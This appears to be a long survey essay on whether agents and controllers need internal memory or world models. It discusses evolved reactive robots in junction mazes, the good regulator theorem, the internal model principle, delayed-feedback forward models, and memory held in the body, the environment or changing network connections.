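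The reactive robot's position in the corridor could encode two turns. After two markers on the right, the robot moved to the right side of the corridor. It turned right at the first junction because the right wall was nearer, came out on the right side of the next corridor, and turned right again at the second junction. After a right marker followed by a left one, it moved right and then back towards the centre. It still turned right at the first junction, but because it started the turn from a different position, it came out on the left side of the next corridor and so turned left at the second junction. Carvalho and Nolfi could predict the robot's final destination with 84% accuracy from its position and heading 40 centimetres before the first junction.

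The robot usually recovered from small disturbances, because its responses led to the same destination from a range of nearby positions, but it did not recover from larger errors. When the correct route was left and then right, the robot went left twice in 46.7% of trials, typically because noise had pushed it from one range of positions into another. Carvalho and Nolfi accepted that no simple reactive controller fully solved the task in their set-up, but their result is far above what luck or a fixed route could achieve.

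The robots with internal neurons still used their position to store information, taking up different positions after different markers and steering by them. Their internal state helped them line up more consistently before the first marker and keep the different paths further apart. Ziemke and Thieme found a similar mixture of internal state and position in a maze with two lights before the first junction. After a left light, their network changed its connections and the robot drove diagonally, so the angle at which it met the far wall helped determine its first turn.

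### Whether memory has been removed or only moved

A defender of memory can reply that these robots have only moved their memory outside the controller. The nine-light agent's distance from the middle is a trace of the past lights, and it affects the final turn. Putting the agent back in the middle erases this trace, and the agent then does no better than chance. Fox and Tishby's equivalence between an agent with memory and a reactive agent in an enlarged world supports this reply, because we could count the agent's position as part of its memory without changing any probabilities.

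The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the controller has a memory. The controller still chooses each action from the current observation alone, and the original question was whether such a controller could succeed. A researcher who inferred a memory from the robot's behaviour and then searched its circuits for a stored count would not find one. The experiments show that an agent can integrate information over time without having internal state, but they don't refute the claim that some trace of the past must survive.

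Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what we count as the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) sorts systems into three classes. Reactive systems map inputs directly to outputs, systems in the second class have internal states and fixed rules, and adaptive systems have rules that change with their past activity. The nine-light agent's controller is reactive, but if we count the agent's position as a state of the system, the agent belongs to the second class.

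Storing information in the robot's position requires nothing extra, because the robot has to be somewhere in the corridor anyway. But the robot risks losing the information if it uses its position for anything else. An obstacle that forced every robot to pass along the right wall would erase a count stored this way, but not one kept in an internal counter.

### Changes that close the route

If an experimenter carries the nine-light agent to the junction after the last light and always puts it down in the same place, facing the same way, its success rate falls to 50%, while an agent with an internal counter still succeeds in 73% of trials. Carrying alone does not cause the drop, since the count is not lost if the experimenter preserves the agent's distance from the middle.

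Fixing the agent's position during the delay has a similar weakness. An agent that moved to the left wall before the delay is still there afterward, so its position can preserve the cue. The experimenter must either hold the agent in the middle from before the first light or return it to the middle before the delay begins. If the hold starts after the third light, the agent's position still reflects the majority of the first three lights, which is enough for 65% success. The experimenter must also remove any marks on the ground and reset other parts of the body that could hold the cue.

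Carvalho and Nolfi moved their robots during trials from a position that led to one destination to a position that led to another. The reactive robot and the robot with unconnected internal neurons went to the destination that matched the new position in 98% of cases, regardless of which markers they had passed. The robot with connections among its internal neurons still reached the original destination in 60% of cases, which shows that it had a second, internal record of the markers. That record was short-lived or fragile. When the experimenters blocked the robot for one second after moving it, it reached the original destination in only 20% of cases, and when they blocked it for three seconds, it never did.

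They also evolved robots in corridors only 29 centimetres wide, which left about six centimetres on each side of a centred robot. Performance fell sharply for all three types of controller. The narrower corridors should have helped the controllers with internal neurons if, as some researchers had suggested, easy reactive solutions trap evolution and prevent memory from developing. Most of the best robots could reach only one of the four destinations, but two with connected internal neurons reached three. These two succeeded in about three quarters of their trials, roughly as often as the best reactive robot in the wide maze.

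## The case that every successful controller has a model of its world

A robot that swerves towards a light and then follows the nearer wall has no internal state and no map. One tradition in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, implies that the robot is still a model of its surroundings because it succeeds. Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove this for all regulators, meaning anything that keeps an outcome under control, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

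Conant and Ashby wanted to settle the practical question of whether an engineer designing a regulator, such as traffic control for an airport, needs to build a model of the system first. A proof that successful regulation requires a model would show that the modeling is necessary. They also argued that if the brain regulates its owner's survival successfully and efficiently, it must learn by forming models of its environment.

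### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem concerns a system in some state s, a regulator that takes an action a, and an outcome z that depends on both. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure the variation by its entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) · log₂ p(z)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread.

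For example, suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, each on a third of days, and a regulator can heat a room, do nothing or cool it. The table gives the resulting room temperature in degrees.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Mild | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| Hot | 28 | 24 | 20 |

A regulator that heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools on hot days keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the entropy of the temperature is zero. If it instead heats on a random half of mild days, the room is at 24 degrees on one day in six, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits.

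The proof generalises from this coin toss. If a regulator takes two different actions in the same state of the system, and they lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy of the outcomes by favouring the action whose outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator can therefore mix actions only if they lead to the same outcome. It can keep just one of those actions without doing any worse, which leaves a rule a = f(s) that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states as seen through the mapping f.

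This is weaker than the claim in their paper's title. Suppose the regulator can also switch on a small lamp, which has no effect on the temperature. A regulator that tosses a coin on mild days to choose between the lamp and doing nothing is still optimal, but its action is no longer a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models and describe them as unnecessarily complex, but by "complex" they mean only needlessly random. Thobani points out in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that a regulator with no noise may be harder to build than one with some.

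### Constant actions and wrong turns

A function can have the same value for every input, so a regulator that always does the same thing may count as a model. Thobani imagines a green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that the golf ball goes in at any putter angle from 60 to 120 degrees. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal, deterministic regulator. Its angle is a function of the hole's location, but the angle gives no information about the location.

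The definition of success is also very permissive. In the cue-and-junction task, the outcome is whether the turn is correct. An agent that always turns towards the light has an outcome entropy of zero, but so does an agent that always turns away from it and fails every time. An agent that always turns left succeeds in half of its trials, and its outcome entropy is one bit, the highest possible with two outcomes. Minimal entropy, like success, therefore requires the turn to depend on the light, but it does not require the turn to be correct.

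The theorem also does not specify how the turn comes to depend on the light. The wall-following robot and a robot with a latch both turn left after a left light and right after a right one. They follow the same function f, so by Conant and Ashby's definition they are equally good models. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* states more generally that the theorem concerns a regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure.

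The same essay extends the theorem to regulators that observe only part of the system. John Wentworth had already treated this case for regulators that maximise expected utility. The essay shows that a regulator with minimal entropy and no needless randomness responds differently to two observations only if they imply different probabilities for the system's state. Such a regulator behaves as if it had calculated those probabilities, but a fixed table from observations to actions could produce the same behaviour without any calculation.

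### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham developed in the 1970s, is a more precise result from control theory. It applies to a controller that must keep some quantity on target despite a disturbance. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarises it, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must, under certain assumptions, contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them.

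For example, suppose a car with cruise control is climbing a hill that slows it with a constant force of 10 units, and the controller senses only how far the speed is below the target. A reactive controller might apply 5 units of force for each kilometre per hour of error. The car then settles at 2 km/h below the target, where the two forces balance. Making the controller more sensitive shrinks the error but cannot remove it, because this controller applies no force when the error is zero. Adding a fixed force of 10 units would remove the error on this hill, but not on hills that slow the car with a different force.

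A controller with internal state can keep a running total instead. It increases its force while the car is too slow and reduces it while the car is too fast, so the force stops changing only when the error is zero. By then the total is 10 units, equal to the force of the hill. The total also behaves like the disturbance, since both are constant. If the disturbance rose and fell at a fixed frequency, the controller would need an oscillator with that frequency.

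Thobani sets out the assumptions of a recent, more general version by Wonham:

- The state of the disturbance determines the states of the controller and of the thing it controls.
- Regulation is perfect, at least eventually.
- While regulation is perfect, the sequence of the controller's states reveals how the disturbance began.
- Only errors affect the controller from outside, so that when there is no error, its next state depends on its present state alone.

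Under these assumptions, each state of the disturbance corresponds to a different state of the controller, and the controller's state changes in step with the disturbance. A controller whose state never changes therefore cannot count as a model of a changing disturbance, although it could for Conant and Ashby.

The principle applies to fewer systems than its name suggests. According to Ruffini, the classical version covers linear systems, and extending it to nonlinear systems requires further assumptions about their structure. The assumption about errors also excludes the cue-and-junction task, because the agent learns of an error only after making the wrong turn.

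### When late information requires a prediction

Some tasks require a controller to work out the present from old information. In primates, the delay in visually guided arm movements can reach 200 to 300 milliseconds, although a fast movement takes only about 150. Volkinshtein and Meir (2009), in *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model*, asked when a controller with delayed observations must have a forward model. They define this as a function F that gives the present state x of the controlled object from the controller's memory m and an observation that is D units of time old:

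xₜ = F(mₜ, xₜ₋D)

In their main example, an object at position x on a line moves at the rate −x + u, where u is a push between −1 and 1. Without a push, it drifts back to zero. The controller must bring the object to a target as fast as possible. The target can be any point from −1 to 1 and can change at any moment. The best rule is to push as hard as possible towards the target.

Suppose the delay is half a unit of time and the latest observation places the object at 0. The object is now at about 0.39 if the controller has been pushing right since that observation was taken, and at about −0.39 if it has been pushing left. A new target of 0 requires a push to the left in the first case and to the right in the second. A reactive controller receives the same delayed observation and the same target in both cases, so it pushes the same way in both and is wrong in one. To succeed, the controller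 has to combine the observation with a record of its own recent pushes, which is a form of temporal integration.

Volkinshtein and Meir's proof works in the same way. Suppose a controller had the same memory and the same delayed observation in two trials, but the object's current location was different in each. If a new target appeared halfway between the two locations, the trials would require opposite pushes, but the controller would make the same push in both and fail in at least one. For a controller that performs every task correctly, memory and the delayed observation must therefore together determine where the object is, so the function F exists.

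The result depends on how varied the tasks are. If −1 and 1 are the only targets, the right push is always at full strength towards the target, wherever the object is. Volkinshtein and Meir note that this memoryless rule is optimal and has no forward model. Their theorem therefore requires that, for any two states of the object, some task has no single first action that is correct in both. They show that a standard model of smooth arm movements meets this condition if the time allowed is part of the task. If the time is fixed, the condition fails and their proof doesn't apply, although a forward model might still be necessary.

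Even when F exists, the controller may not compute it. If the controller stores an old observation and a list of past pushes, an engineer could calculate the object's position from them. The theorem guarantees that the controller contains enough information to determine the position, but not that any part of the controller represents the position itself.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

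The evolved robots that seem to have no model are a difficulty for all of these results. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, addressed this by redefining what it means to have a model. They describe the agent as a machine with an internal state m and the same two rules as the controller with memory described earlier, except that it selects its action r(m) before the next observation updates the state to m′.

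The environment is a second machine. Its state w can include the agent's position, and each action produces a new state and an observation:

(w′, o) = e(w, a)

The two coupled machines form one system whose state is the pair (m, w). The theorem covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, so each pair leads to exactly one next pair.

An observer chooses a good set G, the set of pairs that count as success. A regulating set R is a non-empty subset of G that the system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

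A thermostat shows how the definitions work. Its state is whether its switch is on or off. The room warms by one degree per step while the switch is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. The switch turns on at a reading of 20 degrees or less, turns off at 22 or more, and otherwise stays as it was. The good set includes every temperature from 19 to 25. One regulating set consists of the four pairs that the system cycles through forever: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21.

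Virgo and colleagues define the agent's belief in state m as the set of world states that accompany m in the regulating set:

B(m) = {w : (m, w) is in R}

When the switch is on, the belief attributed to the thermostat is that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 21 or 22. Unlike the belief state of a POMDP, this belief lists the possible temperatures without their probabilities.

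Beliefs must also change sensibly in response to evidence. If a person knows that the world is in one of the states in B(m), takes the action r(m) and then observes o, they can work out which new states are possible. These are every w′ that the environment could produce together with o from some state in B(m). Virgo and colleagues call a belief map consistent if the agent's next belief, B(m′), always includes all of these states. The definition allows B(m′) to include others too, so the reasoner can forget information. For example, a person who saw a reading of 21 would know that the temperature was exactly 21. The thermostat's switch stays on at that reading after a cooler one, so its attributed belief is still "20 or 21".

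The central step of the proof shows that the belief map is consistent exactly when the system cannot leave R, because both conditions require every pair in R to lead to another pair in R. Virgo and colleagues also give each state of the agent a goal, the set of world states that accompany it in G. Since R lies inside G, every world state that the agent "believes" possible satisfies its goal. An observer can therefore interpret any good regulator as an agent that updates its beliefs about the environment and acts to keep its goal satisfied according to those beliefs. Conversely, any system that can be interpreted this way is a good regulator.

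### The doorstop

A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it can never change, whatever happens to it. According to the theorem, an observer can still interpret the doorstop as believing that the world is in one of the states of the regulating set, and as correctly concluding at each step that this is still so, however complicated the environment is. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and say it may not be worth taking seriously.

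Virgo and colleagues place a detective, who questions witnesses and gradually eliminates suspects, at the other extreme. They expect the beliefs attributed to the detective to match what the detective actually knows. Many evolved robots fall between the two extremes because they rely partly on changes in their own state and partly on the dynamics of their bodies and surroundings. For this reason, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin with a model. They offer no method for separating the trivial part of an interpretation from the rest.

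They also insist that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. The observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what counts as success, and which regulating set to use. The choice of regulating set alone can change the beliefs attributed to the agent. In the thermostat example, the largest regulating set includes every temperature from 19 to 24 with the switch on and from 20 to 25 with it off. An observer who chose this set would attribute much vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat, and both interpretations would be consistent.

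### What follows for reactive controllers

The following argument uses only Virgo and colleagues' definitions, but it is not theirs. They do not single out reactive controllers or discuss the cue-and-junction task.

In their framework, a reactive controller is an agent whose state is its last observation, so m′ = o. The belief attributed to it can therefore depend only on that observation. Suppose that two pasts, one with a left light and one with a right light, end in the same observation. If the regulating set includes both, every consistent belief map gives the agent the same belief after either past, and that belief must include both worlds.

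For the cue-and-junction task, we can define the good set to exclude every state in which the trial has ended anywhere except in the arm on the side of the light. There must also be a time limit, or an agent that never left the start would count as a good regulator. We again assume that the agent reaches the junction in the same position, with the same view, whichever side the light was on.

If the regulating set has to include trials with each light, no reactive controller qualifies. As in the earlier proof about the junction, the agent takes the same action in both worlds, and no action is right in both.

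However, the definition of a good regulator allows the regulating set to include only one of the lights. For an agent that always turns left, the observer can choose the set of all states that the agent passes through in a trial with a left light. The set is not empty, the system never leaves it, and every state in it is good. The agent therefore qualifies as a good regulator, and the belief attributed to it at the junction is that the light was on the left. This belief is true throughout the regulating set only because the observer left out the trials in which it would be false.

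A trial with a right light shows that the attributed belief depends little on evidence. The regulating set contains no case in which the agent sees a light on the right, so the agent's attributed belief at that moment is the empty set, which Virgo and colleagues call absurd. At the next step, the agent sees the plain corridor, and its attributed belief is again that the light was on the left. Choosing the largest regulating set would not help. At the junction, that set also includes only worlds with a left light, because this agent fails in the others. To exclude such lucky agents, the observer has to specify which starting situations the regulating set must cover, just as an experimenter has to test both cues.

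The wall-following robot qualifies even if the set must cover both lights. The wall it senses nearby at the junction depends on which light it saw earlier, so the belief attributed to it identifies the correct side. A controller with no internal state can therefore be attributed a belief about a past event.

The result is different if a wedge steers the robot into an arm and the robot can't sense the walls, so that its observation at the junction is the same after either light. Its attributed belief is then that either the light was on the left and the robot is left of the middle, or the light was on the right and the robot is right of the middle. Driving straight ahead solves the task in both cases. The robot is a good regulator, yet its attributed belief at the junction leaves open which side the light was on.

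This framework also treats success as all or nothing. In the task with nine unreliable lights, even an agent with a perfect counter fails in about 27% of trials, so no regulating set can cover every sequence of lights. Virgo and colleagues say that extending their theorem to random systems is not obvious.

### Whether a thermostat has a model

Critics of these theorems often cite the thermostat as a counterexample. In a comment on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader objected that a room thermostat keeps the temperature at the chosen value without modelling or learning anything. The reader also complained that the theorem leaves out time and doesn't let the regulator observe the outcome, though both are central to real control systems. The author replied that the theorem was a toy model and probably useless for most practical control engineering, but that achieving a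 goal often requires reducing the spread of outcomes.

A thermostat acts only after the temperature has started to change. Conant and Ashby considered this kind of control inferior to acting on the cause of the change. They compared the thermostat to the part of a cow's brain that increases heat production once the blood has cooled. Sensors in the cow's skin usually detect cold air first, so it starts to warm itself before its blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby still held that their theorem applies to both kinds of control.

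The argument that a thermostat has no model relies on what engineers normally mean by the word. In a model, quantities correspond to properties of another system, and the relations between those quantities correspond to relations between the properties, so an engineer can use the model to make predictions. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as it warms, so its curvature corresponds to the temperature, but a thermometer can contain the same strip without controlling anything. The thermostat controls the room by a rule that turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another, and this rule is not a copy of anything in the room. The designer may have used a model of the room to choose the two temperatures, but didn't need to put that model into the device.

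If a world model has to make it possible to predict the results of actions, a controller can have internal state without having a world model. The thermostat with two thresholds in the example above has internal state, because at 21 degrees its switch is on if the room has just warmed from 20 and off if it has just cooled from 22. But the position of the switch can't be used to predict what would happen if someone opened a window, or even that heating warms the room. One could reply that any controller's internal state is itself a model, but that uses "model" in a weaker sense that doesn't require such predictions.

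Another reply defines a model as shared information, so a controller has a model of its surroundings if knowing the controller's state allows a shorter description of them. The thermostat meets this condition because, in the four-pair cycle, a switch in the "on" position rules out 22 degrees. A footprint also meets it, because it shares information with the shoe that made it. Shared information is a much weaker requirement than prediction, and people who disagree about whether thermostats have models may agree on every fact about how they work.

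### Regulation as compression

Ruffini has built a theorem on a version of this idea. He treats the world and the regulator as computer programs, and measures the complexity of the world's output by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A regulator is good if the output is simpler with the regulator than without it. Call the difference Δ, in bits. Let M be the information that the two programs share, which is the number of bits saved by describing them together rather than separately. Given the observed output, the probability of a particular pair of programs is then at most

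C · 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. If regulation simplifies the output by 20 bits and the programs share only 5, the bound is C/32,768. Ruffini concludes that a regulator with a large effect on complexity probably shares a lot of information with its world. He does not require it to contain a working copy of that world.

The comparison with an unregulated world handles the golf example, because the ball goes in whatever the putter does, so none of the result is credited to the putter. But other constant actions are still a problem. Suppose a machine prints a million random bits normally, but only zeros while a button is held down. A regulator that always holds the button down simplifies the output by nearly a million bits, yet its program is so short that it can share only a few bits with the machine's. The theorem allows this pair but gives it a tiny probability, because Ruffini assumes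 that each extra bit of length halves a program's probability, and a machine that stores a million random bits needs a very long program.

### Predictions that explain success

Scientists have used these theorems to support much stronger claims about minds. Thobani cites a 2013 paper in which the psychologist Martin Seligman and colleagues invoke Conant and Ashby to argue that the brain must build models of its environment. They mean models that can simulate possible futures. Thobani argues that neither the good regulator theorem nor the internal model principle can support this claim, because things that plainly have no internal model meet the definitions of both.

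One of Thobani's examples is the front suspension of a bicycle. The ground is the source of disturbance, the spring is the controller, and regulation is perfect when the frame stays level. He describes a path whose slope halves at each step until the ground is flat, and shows that this setup satisfies all the assumptions of the internal model principle. Each height of the ground corresponds to a different length of the spring, and the two change together. But the spring's length reflects the ground's height only while the ground is pushing on the spring, so nobody could detach it and use it to predict the rest of the path.

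A defender could respond by requiring the controller to keep matching the disturbance without further input. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock then stays where it is and emits radiation in a pattern that indicates how much time has passed. Its location and the elapsed time together determine whether the present wave is high or low. One can therefore sort the rock's states into two groups that alternate exactly as the waves do, although the waves no longer touch it.

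Thobani gives two reasons why the rock is not a model of the waves. The first is that nobody could read the wave height from the rock without an infinitely long list of its states. This is doubtful for such a simple pattern, because anyone who could count the wave periods from the radiation would only need to know whether the count was odd or even. His other reason, that the rock does not use the correspondence for anything, is more convincing.

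He proposes that a real model must contain variables that serve as predictions about the world, that an agent must be able to use them to guide its behaviour, and that this use must help explain its success. A controller that calculates an object's present position from a delayed observation and its own recent pushes clearly meets all three conditions. The thermostat fails the first because its temperature reading is not a prediction, although it uses the reading and the reading helps explain its success.

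The latch in the cue-and-junction task is harder to classify. The agent uses it, and it explains the agent's success, since flipping it in the corridor would send the agent into the wrong arm. One could interpret a stored "left" as a prediction that the left arm will be correct or as a record of a light that has gone out, and the agent would behave the same way in either case. Thobani holds that every model is a representation but not that every representation is a model, so on his account a latch can represent the light without being a model of the maze.

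## Where a remembering agent keeps its memory

An agent that solves the cue-and-junction task with a latch could instead raise a flag on its roof after a left light and check the flag at the junction. The flag would hold the same information as the latch, but outside the controller. Before deciding where the controller ends, it helps to know what writes the trace in any possible store, what reads it, how long it lasts and what would erase it.

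### Marks outside the agent

Peshkin and colleagues gave a reactive controller external memory bits. They compare this to putting a book by the front door so as not to forget it. The bits are part of the controller's observation, and its actions include setting or clearing a bit. One bit and a fixed table of responses are enough for the cue-and-junction task.

| Observation | Bit read | Movement | Bit written |
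|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the left | either | straight on | 1 |
| Light on the right | either | straight on | 0 |
| Corridor | 0 or 1 | straight on | same as read |
| Junction | 1 | turn left | 1 |
| Junction | 0 | turn right | 0 |

The agent writes a one-bit trace when it sees the light and reads the trace at the junction. The trace lasts until something overwrites it, so the length of the corridor doesn't matter.

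Fox and Tishby's result implies that a reactive rule with a writable bit is equivalent to a controller with internal state. The rule takes an observation o and a bit m, and gives a movement a and a new bit w. Since w depends only on m and o, it follows the familiar update rule m′ = u(m, o). We can express the whole agent as a controller with internal state by treating the pair (w, a) as its new state and letting the read-out rule pick out a. Conversely, given enough bits, a reactive rule can imitate any controller with update rule u and read-out rule r by writing u(m, o) and making the movement r(u(m, o)).

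Peshkin and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn to use such a bit. They ran two learning algorithms on the load-unload problem, in which a cart that can't observe its own load travels between two points. With five locations on the track, the shortest possible trial took nine steps, and the experimenters stopped any trial that lasted four times as long. In 50 runs of 1,000 trials each, both algorithms usually found the nine-step solution and kept it, though they lost it again in a few runs. When the experimenters added a second loading point, where picking up a load brought a penalty, only one algorithm consistently came close to the best policy. The other assigned equal blame to every choice in a failed trial, including the good ones.

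*The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) found that letting an agent write memory bits as part of its actions had not scaled to harder problems, and that learning could fail even with one bit. In the paper's example, an agent had to reach a cookie while an invisible force turned 90% of its upward moves into downward ones. A button switched the force off, so the agent could act optimally with one bit recording whether the button had been pressed. Two standard learning algorithms still failed to solve the task consistently. One reason is that the agent can write anything, true or false. If it records "force off" before pressing the button, it will act as if the way to the cookie were clear. Extra bits also multiply the agent's choices. With four movements and ten bits, it has 4,096 combined actions at every step.

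Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried a buffer that stores actual observations. The agent decides only whether to add the current observation, so it can't record an event that never happened. The same two algorithms did much better with this buffer than with the bit.

An agent can also leave marks without a separate action for writing them, as a walker leaves footprints. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier. Their example is a folded page, which shows that the reader has opened the book before. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, one can shorten it by at least one observation without losing information about what the agent will observe next.

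By this definition, the view of the junction is an artifact of the corridor, because the agent can't reach the junction without seeing the corridor. But the agent can't learn anything about the light from that view. To solve the task, it needs an artifact of the left light, such as the raised flag.

Martin and colleagues also tested how much a visible path reduces the capacity an agent needs. They measured capacity by the number of adjustable weights in agents that searched for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. With the shortest path visible, a simple learning agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 and no path. But the experimenters drew that path, so it didn't record anything the agent had done. The weights also store what the agent has learned over its lifetime, whereas the latch stores what happened in the current trial. In another of their experiments, the path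 forms as the agent moves, which makes it more like a trail of footprints. A language-model agent's transcript of its earlier steps is an external record of this kind.

### Connections that change during a trial

A controller can also store a trace in the connections between its sensors and motors. Ziemke and Thieme built a robot controller from two small networks. The first linked ten sensors directly to two motors and two "context" units. The second used the activity of the context units to calculate new connections for the first, but only when a separate decision unit was at least half active. Otherwise, the connections stayed the same and the robot was reactive.

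Ziemke and Thieme evolved controllers for six mazes. Two had a single junction, two had a light before each of two junctions, and two had both lights before the first junction. In one maze of each pair, the robot had to turn away from each light. A controller's score was the number of trials it completed, up to 20, before it touched a wall, entered a dead end or took more than 400 steps. Ziemke and Thieme report that, for each maze, evolution produced controllers that reached the goal reliably. They give no percentages and refer readers to a separate work by Thieme for detailed results.

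The single-junction maze in which the robot had to turn away from the light shows the mechanism most clearly. A light on the right gradually activated one context unit, which activated the decision unit, and the network then changed its connections. The new connections made the left wheel turn more slowly by default, so the robot followed the left wall into the left arm. After a light on the left, the connections didn't change, and the robot drove straight on and turned right when it met the far wall. The changed connections were therefore the robot's memory of the light on the right, and every later movement depended on them. The memory would last until the network changed its connections again, and restoring the original ones would erase it.

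In the hardest maze, both lights came before the first junction, and the second light had the opposite meaning. The network rewrote its connections once per trial, but for three of the four combinations of lights, it did so when the robot saw a wall. The new connections were the same in all three cases even though the destinations differed, so the connections can't have stored the whole route. The robot's position and heading and the timing of the change presumably supplied the rest. Ziemke and Thieme conclude that the connections often anticipated what the robot would do next and did not represent the lights it had passed.

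### Activity in a fixed network

In other controllers the connections stay fixed and the memory is in the network's changing activity. Chaix-Eichel, Dagar and colleagues (2022), in *From implicit learning to explicit representations*, trained a simulated robot to drive around a figure-8 maze, alternating left and right turns at the same junction. Each correct turn depends on the robot's previous one, but the designers gave it no component for storing the last turn, such as a bit that flips at every visit.

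The controller was a network of 1,400 randomly connected units that received readings from eight distance sensors. The experimenters trained only the output connections, which set the robot's direction. The training data came from about 71 circuits by a simple wall-avoiding robot, which temporary walls forced into the figure of eight. The experimenters then removed these walls and recorded what the sensors would have read without them. The trained network alternated correctly and did not hit the walls.

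Chaix-Eichel and colleagues then used two standard classification programs to predict the robot's next turn from the network's activity while the robot was in the central corridor. Both were 100% accurate. From the sensor readings alone, the same programs were right 57% and 43% of the time, which is about chance. Within a few dozen steps of a right turn, the activity already indicated that the next turn would be to the left. A plot of the activity showed two separate, symmetrical loops, one for each half of the maze.

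The controller therefore had internal state and was not reactive, although the abstract uses the phrase "without an explicit working memory". Past inputs changed the activity of its units, and this activity affected its steering. At each step a unit kept about 98% of its previous activity and took the rest from new input. On its own, this would leave about 0.2% of the original activity after the 350 or so steps between one decision and the next, so the connections among the units must help to preserve the trace. The sensor readings probably also renew it while the robot is still in one of the side loops, where the walls look different on the left and the right.

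The robot could use this trace only to alternate. To make it drive twice around each loop, the experimenters had to add two inputs that signalled the next turn in the central corridor. With these inputs, it could follow any sequence of left and right loops. An agent that stored its last turn in a separate bit could change its behaviour by changing the rule that reads the bit, but this robot's trace and its habit of alternating were part of the same activity.

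### Slow variables in the body

Hunger, temperature and battery charge change more slowly than an animal or robot moves, so they can carry information about the past. Suppose the agent in the cue-and-junction task starts each trial with 60 units of charge and uses one unit per step, and the left light also fills its battery to 100. A reactive rule that turns left at the junction if more than 60 units remain will be correct in any corridor shorter than 40 steps. In a corridor of 40 steps or more, the charge will have fallen to 60 or below even after the left light, so the agent will always turn right.

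Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke, in *Embodied anticipation in neurocomputational cognitive architectures for robotic agents*, describe an evolved robot that relied on its energy in this way. It moved around a square arena with two identical lights, one with an invisible charging area beneath it. Its energy fell steadily and returned to full whenever it entered this area. Its controller was a single layer of connections from the light, distance and energy sensors to the wheels, with no internal state.

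To find out how the energy level affected the robot's behavior, the experimenters held it constant during each of 500 runs, at levels ranging from empty to full. At levels up to about 40%, the robot mostly drove in large loops from one light to the other. Above about 70%, it mostly circled a single light, and in between it often combined the two patterns. This strategy was sensible because a robot with a full battery must have just visited the charger, so the light beside it is the right one, while a robot with little energy should look elsewhere. The energy level recorded how recently the robot had recharged, and the robot's position recorded where.

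Montebelli and colleagues describe this as a system of purely reactive parts that can integrate information over time. They consider the objection that a designer could replace the battery with a slow neuron. In a simulation both are numbers that change by a rule, so they differ only in label. They reply that the slow rate of change is what matters, and that any boundary between inside and outside is a convenience for whoever analyses the system. By the definitions used here, the controller is reactive because it senses the robot's energy level, and replacing the battery reading with a slow neuron would give the controller internal state without changing how the robot moves.

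Living things without neurons can also store traces in their bodies. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, describes how the tubes in the organism's body thicken near food and shrink further away. This pattern records where the food was and affects how the organism responds when it later meets food in the same direction.

### Why stored information can mislead

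The best reason for preferring reactive designs is that stored information can become false. Gat (1993), in *On the Role of Stored Internal State*, argued that the problems with memory in robots come from the predictions it implicitly contains. A robot that stores "the door is open" and acts on it a minute later assumes that nobody has closed the door since.

Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) explains how a robot's stored state can become wrong. A robot that follows a plan stores the number of the step it has reached, and this number is correct only if the earlier steps worked as expected. If one of them failed, the robot carries out the rest of the plan in the wrong place. Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome", because a researcher has to run after the robot to press its emergency stop button. A controller with no stored state can't fail in this way.

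The cue-and-junction task can show how quickly a memory loses its value. Suppose that the goal may move to the other arm while the agent is in the corridor, with probability p at each step. After n steps, an agent that turns to the side of the light succeeds with probability

(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

If p is 1%, the agent succeeds in about 91% of trials after 10 steps, 68% after 50 and 57% after 100, which is still better than a coin toss. Memory does harm when it replaces information the agent could see. If a sign at the junction shows where the goal is now, a reactive agent that reads the sign is always right, while an agent that relies instead on a memory 50 steps old fails in about a third of its trials.

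The same calculation applies if the agent stores the side of the light as an external bit or as its position in the corridor, because neither changes when the goal moves. Gat's argument therefore applies to every kind of trace. Moving the memory out of the controller doesn't stop it from becoming outdated, so agents that can sense the relevant fact again have the advantage.

Gat still saw a use for memory in robots. Sonar pulses sometimes bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, so the wall seems to vanish, but a robot that remembers the wall will avoid hitting it. He recommended storing only what is predictable, using it to guide the robot's actions without controlling them directly, and giving the robot a way to detect and recover from failures. In his designs, the layer that controls movement should store as little state as possible, and most of that state should expire after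 a fixed time. This limits how long an error can last, but the agent would fail in any corridor that took longer than that to cross.

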